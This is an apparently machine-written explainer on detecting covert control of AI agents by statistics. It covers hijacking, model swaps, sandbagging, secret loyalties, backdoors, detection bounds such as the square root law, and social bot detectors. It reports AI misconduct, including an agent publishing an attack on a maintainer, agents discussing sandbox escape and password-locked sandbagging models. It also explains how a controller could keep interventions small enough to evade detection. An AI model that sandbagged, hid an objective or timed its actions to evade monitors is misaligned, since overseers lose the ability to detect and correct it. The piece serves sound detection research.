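# Can Behavioral Statistics Reveal Covert Control of an AI Agent?

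## What counts as covert control of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It can search the web, run code, send email or post on a forum, sometimes for days without a person operating it. People who rely on an agent's recommendations or its work usually assume they know whose instructions it follows. Covert control is influence over an agent's behavior that stays hidden from the people who rely on the agent or oversee it. The controller, if there is one, may be a person, an organization or another program. Behavioral statistics is the attempt to detect covert control from the outside. It involves measuring when an agent acts, how it writes and what it does, then asking whether an agent without hidden influence would plausibly have behaved the same way.

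### Where control can enter

According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the most popular definition of an agent is agent = model + harness. The model is a trained network that reads text and produces more text. The harness is the software around it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as "everything the model needs and does not itself supply". This includes at least a memory to carry information from one call to the next and tools to act with. Authors still draw the boundary in different places.

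The two parts work in a loop. The harness assembles a context, which is all the text the model will read on this turn: standing instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and stored memories. The model writes a continuation. If the continuation contains a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as a literature search, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model's only information about the world comes from its training and this context. Anyone who can add text to the context can therefore influence what the agent does next.

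*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) adds the environment in which the agent acts and the principal to the equation. The principal is the person or institution that gives the agent an objective and the authority to pursue it. The paper distinguishes the principal from the operator, who may approve, monitor or take over the agent's work on the principal's behalf. With a hobbyist's agent, one person is usually both.

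Each part of the agent gives someone a way to influence it. An operator can type a message or edit a configuration file, and an outsider can plant text where the harness will fetch it. The company that serves the model can replace it with another. Whoever trained the model can train hidden behavior into its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

Influence on an AI agent is covert when what the audience believes about the agent differs from what actually drives it. Influence alone is not enough, because every agent is under somebody's influence. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) studied Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and pointed out that human-written files set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. The company calls this delegated agency. Zhu and Cai likewise warn against treating every human intervention as proof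 that a system is not an agent. The same configuration file can be an open instruction to the operator and a hidden one to a stranger reading the agent's posts. A file that gives an agent a sarcastic personality deceives nobody who knows that agents have such files, but a file telling the agent to praise one company's products would deceive most readers, even though both work by the same mechanism.

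### Five cases

In the simplest case, a person secretly directs an agent that others believe is autonomous. Moltbook presented itself as closed to humans, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that its exposed backend let people post as any agent.

In a second case, an outsider takes over a working agent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, calls this agent hijacking. An attacker puts malicious instructions into data the agent will read, such as an email, file or website. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that this works because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data in one input. The outsider need not be a criminal. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind links and buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. The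 prompts told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These were attempts, and their effectiveness varied by assistant and over time.

The provider may also change the model itself, either by quietly serving a smaller model than the one the customer paid for or by updating the model without notice. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists model substitution among the causes an investigator should consider, and notes that a silent update can remove the system under investigation before anyone examines it. Most such updates are presumably routine maintenance, but they count as covert control when customers rely on a declared model and receive another.

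Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. If a model that could help with a dangerous task fails the test for that task, its developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, so adding the password revealed their actual ability. Such models are called model organisms because researchers give them a known flaw to test whether detectors can find it. Taylor and colleagues say that in ordinary development, underperformance could come from a model's own strategic reasoning, a bad actor's training, or a mistake, such as a developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge but only hiding it.

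The fifth case is a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it. If the goal favors a particular principal, it is a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in that direction. The models behaved as standard assistants with everyone else.

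Directing, hijacking and swapping all require somebody outside the model to act at a particular time. A record covering that time may show a break, such as a post at an odd hour, a sudden change of vocabulary, or a tool the agent had never used before. Sandbagging and hidden objectives are dispositions the model has from the first day, so the record will show no such break when they appear. Instead, the model behaves differently in different situations. It may give worse answers under test than in ordinary use, or different advice to one kind of user. Finding such a disposition requires deliberately varying the situation or comparing the model with one known not to have the disposition. If the disposition arose by accident, nobody is controlling the agent, and the word "control" fits only loosely.

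Some cases blur this distinction. An instruction planted in an assistant's memory by a click comes from outside, but it may take effect weeks later. An observer who starts watching after the click sees a steady preference for one vendor, much like the one a trained loyalty would produce.

### What an observer can see

How much of this is visible depends on who is looking. From least access to most, an observer may have:

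1. Timestamps, which record when the agent posted, replied or called a service.
2. Text, meaning whatever the agent wrote.
3. Actions and tool calls: the files it opened, the searches it ran, the purchases it made, and their order.
4. Token probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each candidate for the next word or piece of a word before one of them appears.
5. Internal activity, the values inside the network as it computes.
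6. Training access, which can mean the data that shaped the model, the ability to train it further, or both.

Behavioral statistics means the first three. A reader of a public forum can see timestamps, text, and the agent's public actions. The firm that runs the agent normally holds the full record of tool calls in its logs. Someone watching a forum can only study what the agent happens to do, while a customer with access to the model can send it the same prompt a thousand times, which helps a great deal in detecting a disposition that shows only under certain conditions.

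Auditors usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they disagree on what counts as grey-box. A black-box audit uses only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes token probabilities and some internal activity in grey-box access, and leaves training data off the scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also counts some further training of the model as grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term for access to logs and tool-call traces without the model's weights. Behavioral statistics therefore cover all of what they call black-box evidence and part of what they call grey-box.

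The paper uses a thought experiment to show how limited access restricts what an investigator can establish. A financial firm's assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, a planted instruction, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool. The provider, who holds the training data, traces the fault to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm can use its logs to show that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behavior. The regulator, like most outside observers, sees only outputs. It can establish that the assistant misbehaves systematically, but not whether the cause lies in the model or in its inputs.

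### Unusual, controlled, attributed

Reports about suspicious agents tend to treat three claims as one: that a behavior is unusual, that someone controls it, and that a particular party does. Showing that a behavior is unusual requires a baseline of how comparable agents behave. To show that someone controls it, an investigator has to rule out innocent causes, such as a new task, a server outage or a busy day on the forum. Identifying the controller requires evidence that distinguishes one suspect from everyone else who could have done it.

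In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, who had rejected its code. The maintainer reconstructed the agent's activity in a post in the series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. No person keeps such hours, and the maintainer took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work, but much weaker evidence of who wanted the attack, because an operator could have sent one short message during those 59 hours without disturbing the rhythm.

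A plot of the agent's activity by time of day was even less informative. In the AI Incident Database's copy of the post (2026), the maintainer explains that the agent was often answering other people, so the plot probably reflected when American users were awake more than anything about the agent.

The operator later came forward anonymously, denied ordering the attack and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. Nobody could verify this. The operator also reported switching among models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent did, so a change of model can come from the operator as well as from a provider. In a later installment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer weighed the evidence, including the style of apostrophe in each text, and put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted on its own, 20% that the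 operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had written it while posing as an AI. These odds are one careful person's judgment, but they show how much doubt can remain even when the agent's complete activity record is public and someone has admitted to owning it.

An AI agent can be traced to a company without proof that anyone controlled what it did. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, in June 2026 a moderator removed a batch of odd edits from a dormant German wiki as spam. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers who later traced the posts to AI agents could only make an educated guess that the agents were OpenAI's until the company confirmed it. The confirmation did not show that anyone had told the agents to make the posts.

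### How to score a detector

A detector is any rule that flags some cases as controlled and passes the rest. Its quality depends on four counts. In one round of Taylor and colleagues' exercise, a team of testers received five models and had to find which ones were sandbagging without training any of them. The result was as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models (2) | 1 | 1 |
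| Benign models (3) | 3 | 0 |

The true positive rate is the share of controlled cases that the detector flags, here one of two, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here three of three, or 100%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here one of four, or 25%. The base rate is the share of controlled cases in the whole population, here two of five, or 40%. Precision falls as controlled agents become rarer, even if the true and false positive rates stay the same.

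Two further measures each combine the counts into one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, 2 × precision × true positive rate ÷ (precision + true positive rate), which gives 0.33 here. It ignores innocent cases correctly left unflagged, so a detector that flags indiscriminately can get a high score. Flagging all five models would have scored 0.57.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to detectors that give each case a score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen controlled case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the testers' flags are the only scores, the table yields six pairs of one sandbagger and one benign model. Three pairs are tied and the benign model scores as more suspicious in the other three, so the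 AUC is 0.25. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, since five models are far too few to estimate any of these rates, as Taylor and colleagues caution. A detector with a high AUC can still have poor precision, because AUC does not depend on the base rate.

All of these measures describe how a detector performed on the cases it was tested on. An adaptive adversary is a controller who learns how the detector works and changes behavior in response. CAISI saw the effect of adaptation when it tested hijacking attacks against an agent built on a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack that specialists developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Those figures measure an old model's resistance to hijacking, not evasion of a detector, but a detector's true positive rate can also fall sharply when controllers adapt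 to it. Anyone reporting such a rate should therefore state whether the controllers in the test knew which signals the detector used.

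## How much evidence does detection need?

Whatever signals a detector uses, its error rates cannot fall below a limit that depends on how differently controlled and uncontrolled agents behave. P is the probability distribution over everything an agent might do when nobody controls it covertly, and Q is the distribution when somebody does. A detector looks at a record of behavior and decides whether it came from P or Q. Much of the relevant mathematics comes from research on messages hidden in images and radio signals.

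Suppose a purchasing agent repeatedly chooses between two equally good suppliers, A and B. It picks A half the time when uncontrolled and 60% of the time under covert control. How many purchases does an observer need to see to detect the control?

### The best possible test

The likelihood ratio of an observation x is Q(x)/P(x), the probability of x under control divided by its probability without control. A purchase from A has a ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a purchase from B has a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the purchases are independent, the ratios multiply. Eight purchases from A and two from B give 1.2⁸ × 0.8² ≈ 2.75, so this record is about 2.75 times as likely under control as without it. The likelihood ratio test flags the agent when the product passes a chosen threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, at any given false positive rate, no other test catches a larger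 share of controlled cases. Any limit on this test therefore applies to every detector, including a trained neural network.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart P and Q are. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For a list of separate outcomes this equals

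TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the two suppliers it is 0.1. The best test's false positive rate and miss rate add up to 1 − TV. An observer who sees one purchase and flags the agent if it is from A has a false positive rate of 50% and a miss rate of 40%, for a total of 90%. Flagging agents by coin toss gives a total of 100%.

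Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how fast evidence accumulates. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the agent really is controlled:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

For the suppliers, the KL divergence is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.02 per purchase. KL divergence adds up over independent observations, so the total for 100 purchases is 100 times the value for one. TV has no such simple rule, which is why Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, work with KL divergence and convert it at the end using Pinsker's inequality, which states that TV is at most √(D/2). If a record's total KL divergence is close to zero, no test on that record can do much better than guessing.

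### One observation or many

In 2023 two groups, both with members at the University of Maryland, drew opposite conclusions from this mathematics about whether anyone can recognize AI-written text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

At any threshold, a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The formula follows from plotting the maximum true positive rate against the false positive rate and taking the area under the curve.

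Under this bound, an AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55. Catching 90% of machine text while falsely flagging 1% of human text requires a TV of at least 0.89, so the two distributions must hardly overlap. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would get harder as models learned to imitate people more closely. As evidence, they estimated the TV between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and found that it shrank as the model grew. They had to sort the whole vocabulary into five groups to make the estimate feasible, so the trend is more informative than the exact values. The theorem holds for any two distributions, including those of an agent's purchases or posting times.

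Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an observer rarely has to judge from one sample. Someone investigating a suspected bot account, for example, can read hundreds of its posts. As the number of independent samples grows, the TV between the two possible collections of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast, even if the TV for a single sample is tiny. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving the single-sample TV quadruples the number needed.

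In the supplier example, the AUC after one purchase can be no higher than 0.595. After 100 purchases, an uncontrolled agent has bought from supplier A about 50 times, give or take 5, and a controlled one about 60 times. A cutoff at 55 is wrong about 16% of the time. After 400 purchases, the best cutoff is wrong about 2% of the time.

Experiments with text showed the same pattern. When Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Disguising the machine text reduced another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still did better on longer text. Chakraborty and colleagues' claim that the likelihood ratio test always reaches the AUC ceiling is too strong. In the supplier example, the best possible AUC from one purchase is 0.55, below the ceiling of 0.595.

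The two theorems are compatible because the AUC bound still holds for a large collection of samples if TV is recalculated for the whole collection. The groups disagreed instead about how many samples an observer can get from one source and how small the gap per sample will become. An agent that works for days leaves a long record, which favors the group that is optimistic about detection.

A long record may still contain few independent observations. If an agent writes 100 replies in one thread while following one instruction, an observer may learn little more from all of them than from the first few. An observer who treats all 100 as independent will be far too confident. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to samples that come in related clusters. The number of samples required rises with the size of the clusters and the strength of the correlation inside them.

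### A controller who acts rarely

A purchasing agent would pick A 60% of the time if a controller dictated A in one purchase out of five and left the rest alone. The controller could also step in less often. Let q be the share of decisions that the controller makes, and R the distribution of behavior in those decisions. The observer then has to distinguish P from the mixture

Q = (1 − q)P + qR.

Statisticians call this sparse mixture detection, and *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) sets out the problem in this general form. Diluting control shrinks TV in proportion to q, but it shrinks KL divergence much faster. Bloch (2015), in *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels*, shows that for small q

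D(Q‖P) ≈ (q²/2) × χ²(R‖P), where χ²(R‖P) = Σ (R(x) − P(x))²/P(x).

The last quantity is the chi-squared distance between controlled and ordinary decisions. The square of q appears because most of the evidence cancels. Control makes some actions more likely and must make others less likely by the same total amount. The likelihood ratio is 1 + q·s(x), where s(x) = (R(x) − P(x))/P(x). The average of s under P is zero, so the term proportional to q drops out of the KL divergence. The remaining term is half of q² times the average of s², and that average is the chi-squared distance.

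For the suppliers, if the controller always dictates A, the chi-squared distance is exactly 1. The number of decisions needed follows from the Chernoff–Stein lemma. If the observer keeps the miss rate fixed, the false positive rate of the best test falls roughly as e^(−nD) after n decisions. Reaching a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about ln(1,000)/D, or 6.9/D, decisions.

| Share of purchases controlled (q) | Share bought from A | KL divergence per purchase | Purchases needed | Controlled purchases among them |
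|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.13 | 53 | 26 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.005 | 1,400 | 140 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.00005 | 138,000 | 1,400 |

The top row is easy to check by hand because an uncontrolled agent picks A ten times in a row with probability 1 in 1,024. The test would catch about three-quarters of controlled agents in the last two rows. Catching 90% would take about 1,900 purchases at q = 10% and 191,000 at q = 1%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that purchases are independent and that the observer already knows which supplier the controller favors.

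### The square root law

The last column of the table rises as the controller steps in less often. A controller who steps in 1% of the time makes ten times as many interventions before detection as one who steps in 10% of the time.

Chance variation can hide a controller's interventions. Over n purchases, the number an uncontrolled agent makes from A has a standard deviation of √n/2. If a controller forces k purchases to come from A, about half of them would have come from A anyway, so the count rises by about k/2. This is a shift of (k/2) ÷ (√n/2) = k/√n standard deviations. About √n interventions therefore raise the count by one standard deviation, an increase that an uncontrolled agent exceeds by chance about one time in six. In a million purchases, a controller could hide 1,000 interventions this way.

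Under the square root law, an observer with a long enough record will almost certainly notice interventions if their number grows faster than √n. If their number grows more slowly, every test eventually becomes little better than guessing.

The law comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking objects such as digital photographs. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, dates the conjecture to 2005 and the first proof to 2006. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity*, ran experiments with three real hiding methods and four detectors, and the results closely matched the law. The simplest proof assumes that pixels are independent. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity for Markov Covers*, proved the law for sequences in which each element depends on the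 one before, which is closer to how an agent's decisions follow one another.

Engineers found a similar law for radio transmissions. Bash and colleagues proved in 2012 that a sender can pass about √n bits in n uses of a noisy channel without a listener noticing the transmission. The review *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains that the total power of the background noise over n measurements varies by about √n, so a signal smaller than that cannot be distinguished from the noise. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) concludes that covert capacity per use of the channel is zero, because √n becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) considers a listener who has extra information.

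None of these proofs concerns AI agents. They carry over to the extent that an agent's decisions, like pixels or radio noise, have a stable distribution and the interventions are scattered among them unpredictably. The scattering matters because an observer who suspects that a controller acts only on the largest purchases can ignore the rest. If 1,000 hidden interventions sit among the 10,000 largest of a million purchases, the shift within that group is 1,000/√10,000, or ten standard deviations. The law also concerns the number of interventions, regardless of their value, so 1,000 purchases that nobody can distinguish from luck could still involve a great deal of money.

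Pooling agents helps the observer in a similar way. If one controller steers 100 agents toward A, each by half a standard deviation, no single record looks odd, but the combined record is off by five standard deviations. Ker studied the equivalent problem of a message spread over many images. The amount that could be hidden still followed a square root law, and in 2010 nobody knew a good general way to combine the evidence.

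The law assumes that the controller disturbs the overall distribution. Ker points out that a hider who knows P exactly can match it, and the hidden payload can then grow in proportion to the length of the record. A controller who kept the split between suppliers at 50–50 while choosing which contracts went to A would not change the supplier count. To detect this, the observer would have to record what each contract was for. Ker doubts that anyone knows the exact distribution of real photographs, and the distribution of an agent's behavior is hardly simpler.

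### Actions an uncontrolled agent never takes

The formula for diluted control does not apply if the controller does something that has zero probability under P, because the chi-squared distance and the KL divergence are then infinite. Bloch treats this case separately and concludes that covert communication becomes impossible, because seeing such an action once is enough to detect it. If every controlled decision includes the impossible action and q is 1%, an observer has a 95% chance of seeing it within about 300 decisions, compared with the 138,000 that the supplier count required.

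A record of past behavior cannot establish that an action has zero probability. Suppose an uncontrolled agent has made 10,000 decisions without taking a particular action. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, so the agent might well take the action in its next 10,000 decisions. To treat a single occurrence as decisive, the observer needs a reason why an uncontrolled agent could not have produced it. An odd choice of words or a post at an unusual hour is not enough, because an uncontrolled agent could produce either. A message signed with a cryptographic key that the agent's software cannot reach would be enough. It would show that somebody with the key took part, though that person might have stolen it.

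Actions that are very unusual but not impossible fall in between. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) analyzes a model in which ordinary observations follow a bell curve and a few hidden ones follow the same curve shifted to the right. The larger the shift, the fewer hidden observations are needed for detection. With a million observations and a shift of 2.6 standard deviations, the boundary between undetectable and detectable is about 32 hidden observations, far below the 1,000 of the square root law. The boundary is exact only as the number of observations grows without limit, so 32 indicates the order of magnitude. To detect such actions, it helps to look at the extremes of a record as well as its averages.

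### Behavior that waits for a trigger

A controller that acts rarely leaves weak evidence, but a longer record can strengthen it. A hidden behavior that appears only after a particular input, called a trigger, may leave none. Lamerton and Roger's models, which showed their loyalty only to certain users, are close to this case. If no test contains the trigger, P and Q assign the same probability to every answer the observer will see. TV and KL divergence are then zero, every likelihood ratio is 1, and the AUC stays at 0.5 even after a million prompts.

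An observer can try to hit the trigger by luck. This is again a dilution problem, where q is the chance that a random prompt contains the trigger. If the trigger is a password of eight random lowercase letters, each guess has a 1 in 209 billion chance of being right.

A cleverer search may not help either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that it can fail for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key that lets it get the decision it wants by making a tiny change to any application. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one application on which the tampered model and an untampered one would give different decisions. The bank will therefore find nothing wrong,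 however many past loans it uses to measure the model's accuracy.

The proof ties the backdoor to a digital signature, so finding a disagreement would amount to forging the signature. It therefore depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and which most modern cryptography also depends on. The proof also assumes that the observer has a realistic amount of computing time and can only submit inputs and read outputs. Someone with unlimited time could try every input, and someone who inspected the model's internals might notice the signature check, which the construction does not hide.

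Goldwasser and colleagues also hid backdoors from observers who have the complete model and its training data. This stronger result covers only particular kinds of simple network and rests on further assumptions, such as that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The theorems concern classifiers, and extending them to agents that write text and call tools would take further argument.

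The theorem about outside observers covers inputs that the observer can find without the key. A log of ordinary use is different because it may contain the altered applications. A bank, for example, can later measure whether too many approved loans default. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest disabling backdoors without finding them, for instance by averaging the model's answers over slightly varied copies of each input. This works only if the defender can bound the size of the hidden changes.

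### When controlled agents are rare

Suppose a detector catches 90% of controlled agents and falsely flags 5% of uncontrolled ones, and that 1% of agents are controlled. Among 10,000 agents, 100 are controlled, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 uncontrolled agents. Of the 585 flagged agents, only 90 are controlled, a precision of about 15%.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A flag is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely for a controlled agent as for one that is not. Before the test, the odds of control were 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%.

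For 90% precision, the odds that a flagged agent is controlled must be 9 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 891. A detector that still catches 90% of controlled agents would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000, the rate used in the table of purchases. If only one agent in 1,000 is controlled, the original detector's precision falls below 2%.

Rerunning the same detector on flagged agents will help only if the second run makes different mistakes. An innocent agent with an unusual job, for example, will look unusual every time. A flag at 15% precision raises the chance that an agent is covertly controlled from 1% to 15%. It can help decide which agents deserve a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for shutting one down.

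### The baseline has to be right

These calculations all assume that the observer knows P. In practice, the observer has to estimate it, usually from the agent's past behavior or from other agents that seem comparable. If the baseline and test samples are the same size, chance variation in the baseline doubles the number of decisions needed in each. At q = 10%, the observer would need 2,800 purchases for the baseline and another 2,800 for the test, instead of 1,400 for the test alone.

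More data can reduce that kind of error but cannot correct for a baseline that has moved. Suppose supplier A improves its delivery times and an uncontrolled agent begins to choose it 51% of the time instead of 50%. Over 138,000 purchases, the standard deviation of that share is about 0.13 percentage points, so a one-point increase is more than seven standard deviations. A test designed to detect a controller at q = 1% would flag this uncontrolled agent almost every time, and a longer record would make the false alarm even more likely.

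Agents undergo many such shifts. A provider can update the model, an operator can edit the standing instructions, and a new task can change which tools the agent uses and when. Some of these changes are visible only to the people who made them. Ker similarly complained that the available statistical models of photographs were very inaccurate.

Uncertainty about the baseline also lets a controller intervene more often without being detected. Bloch notes that a sender may be able to beat the square root law when the statistics of the channel are imperfectly known or the listener does not know when to listen. If an observer has to accept any share between 49% and 51% as normal, a controller can dictate 2% of all purchases indefinitely. In a million purchases that is 20,000 interventions, compared with about 1,000 if the baseline were known precisely.

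The controller has to know the baseline too. According to the review by Bash and colleagues, a hider who keeps collecting innocent material can learn to imitate it well enough to hide more than the square root law allows. Detection therefore depends heavily on which side knows the agent's ordinary behavior better, and an operator who secretly steers an agent will usually know it better than an outside observer.

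The best way to deal with a shifting baseline is to run a second copy of the agent, with the same model, harness and instructions, on the same tasks at the same time. An update or a change in the market then affects both copies, and the observer can look for any remaining difference. Some tests for swapped models similarly compare a service with a reference copy of the model it claims to run. The firm that operates an agent can set up this comparison if it trusts its own copy of the instructions. Outsiders usually have to build their baseline from other people's agents, which run on different models and do different work.

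## What did social bot detection get right and wrong?

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to detect social bots, which are social media accounts that software runs wholly or partly. They judge strangers' accounts from the outside, by comparing them with other strangers' accounts. Some bots openly post computer-generated art or announce world holidays. Others pose as people to advertise, inflate follower counts or promote a candidate. Most of the research concerned Twitter (now X), whose data were easy to obtain.

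### How Botometer scored an account

The best-known detector was Botometer, run by Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). Its developers Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) report in *Botometer 101* that it was answering about a quarter of a million queries a day in 2022. It no longer checks live accounts and now returns stored scores based on data from before June 2023, according to a June 2024 notice in OSoMe's *botometer* software package.

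The original Botometer fetched an account's 200 latest tweets and tweets that mentioned the account. From these it computed more than 1,000 numbers, called features. Profile features included the account's age and whether it still had the default picture. Other features described when the account posted, which words it used and how it was connected to other accounts. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) explains that such features seemed promising because early bots posted very often, repeated themselves and followed far more accounts than followed them.

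A random forest then turned the features into a score between 0 and 1. A random forest is a large set of decision rules that a program learns from example accounts labeled "bot" or "human", and the rules' votes produce the score. Version 4, which *Botometer 101* describes, combined the results of a separate forest for each type of bot and one for humans.

An account with a Botometer score of 0.7 looks more like the bots in the training data than an account at 0.3 does, but the score does not mean it has a 70% chance of being a bot. Researchers who wanted to count bots had to choose a threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found one well-known study that used 0.43 and another that used 0.76. Botometer's website advised against fixed cutoffs.

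Botometer also offered a figure that took the base rate into account. In Yang and colleagues' example, 90% of accounts scoring above 0.96 are bots. The other 10% are human, and this share is one minus precision, though Yang and colleagues call it a false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of all human accounts that score above the threshold, and it could not exceed 2% in this example if 15% of all accounts were bots.

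The results depended on how the training accounts were labeled. People labeled some accounts by looking at their profiles. Researchers labeled others based on how they had found them. They counted 5,918 celebrities as human and 1,087 followers bought from vendors as bots, along with 698 accounts that had declared themselves bots. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no ground truth and no agreed definition of a social bot, and that even experienced researchers cannot classify some accounts.

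On these data, version 4 reached an AUC of 0.99. The developers used cross-validation, repeatedly training on four-fifths of the labeled accounts and testing on the remaining fifth. The test accounts therefore came from the same collections as the training accounts.

### An outside test

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the previous version by scoring 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. They deliberately chose easy cases. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the new bots were self-declared. They also used a labeled dataset from Botometer's developers.

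Botometer's overall AUC was 0.85. Its AUC was 0.93 for separating American politicians from bots, but only 0.76 for separating German politicians from German bots. These figures come from its language-independent score, so the gap remained even without the features based on English.

About 40% of the accounts in the test were bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled them so that bots made up 15%, an estimate of their share on Twitter. The AUC stayed the same because it doesn't depend on the share of bots, but the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.77 to 0.50. This curve plots precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, against recall, another name for the true positive rate, at every threshold. Botometer still did better than guessing, which would score 0.15. But at the threshold of 0.76, precision was only 59%, and the detector missed 80% of the bots. Those figures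 imply a false positive rate of only about 2.5%. When the human accounts were those of the German politicians, precision fell to 24%.

The scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27.2% of the new bots scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others. The same happened to 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Many researchers scored a set of accounts only once, and they might have counted different accounts as bots a week later.

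Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the threshold by hand and found one whose account might be, because her Facebook posts appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. Version 4 of Botometer performed better, but its training data included a set of politicians and bots under Kaiser's name. Adding known failures to the training data is a sensible way to improve a detector, but those accounts can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

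### What the classifiers had learned

In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) investigated why laboratory scores were so high. One of the most popular datasets, cresci-2017, contains 3,474 humans and 10,894 bots. The humans had all tweeted the word "earthquake", because they came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters. In that project, an automated account replied to people who used the word and asked about their situation. Anyone who answered sensibly counted as human.

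Hays and colleagues trained classifiers that applied only one yes/no test to each account. On one dataset, checking for the word "earthquake" classified 98% of the accounts correctly, about two percentage points below the best published model, a deep neural network. On another dataset, TwiBot-20, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best model. The team that built TwiBot-20 had started from well-known users and followed their connections, and had automatically labeled every verified account human.

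One explanation would be that bots are easy to recognize. If so, a detector trained on some datasets should also work on others. To check this, Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all but one of their datasets and tested them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots correctly identified and the share of humans correctly identified. Random guessing would score 0.5.

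| Dataset left out | Balanced accuracy on the other datasets | Balanced accuracy on the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| twibot-2020 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The detectors did well on cresci-2017 and midterm-2018, but both datasets share accounts or collection methods with the training data. On other datasets, the detectors did little better than guessing.

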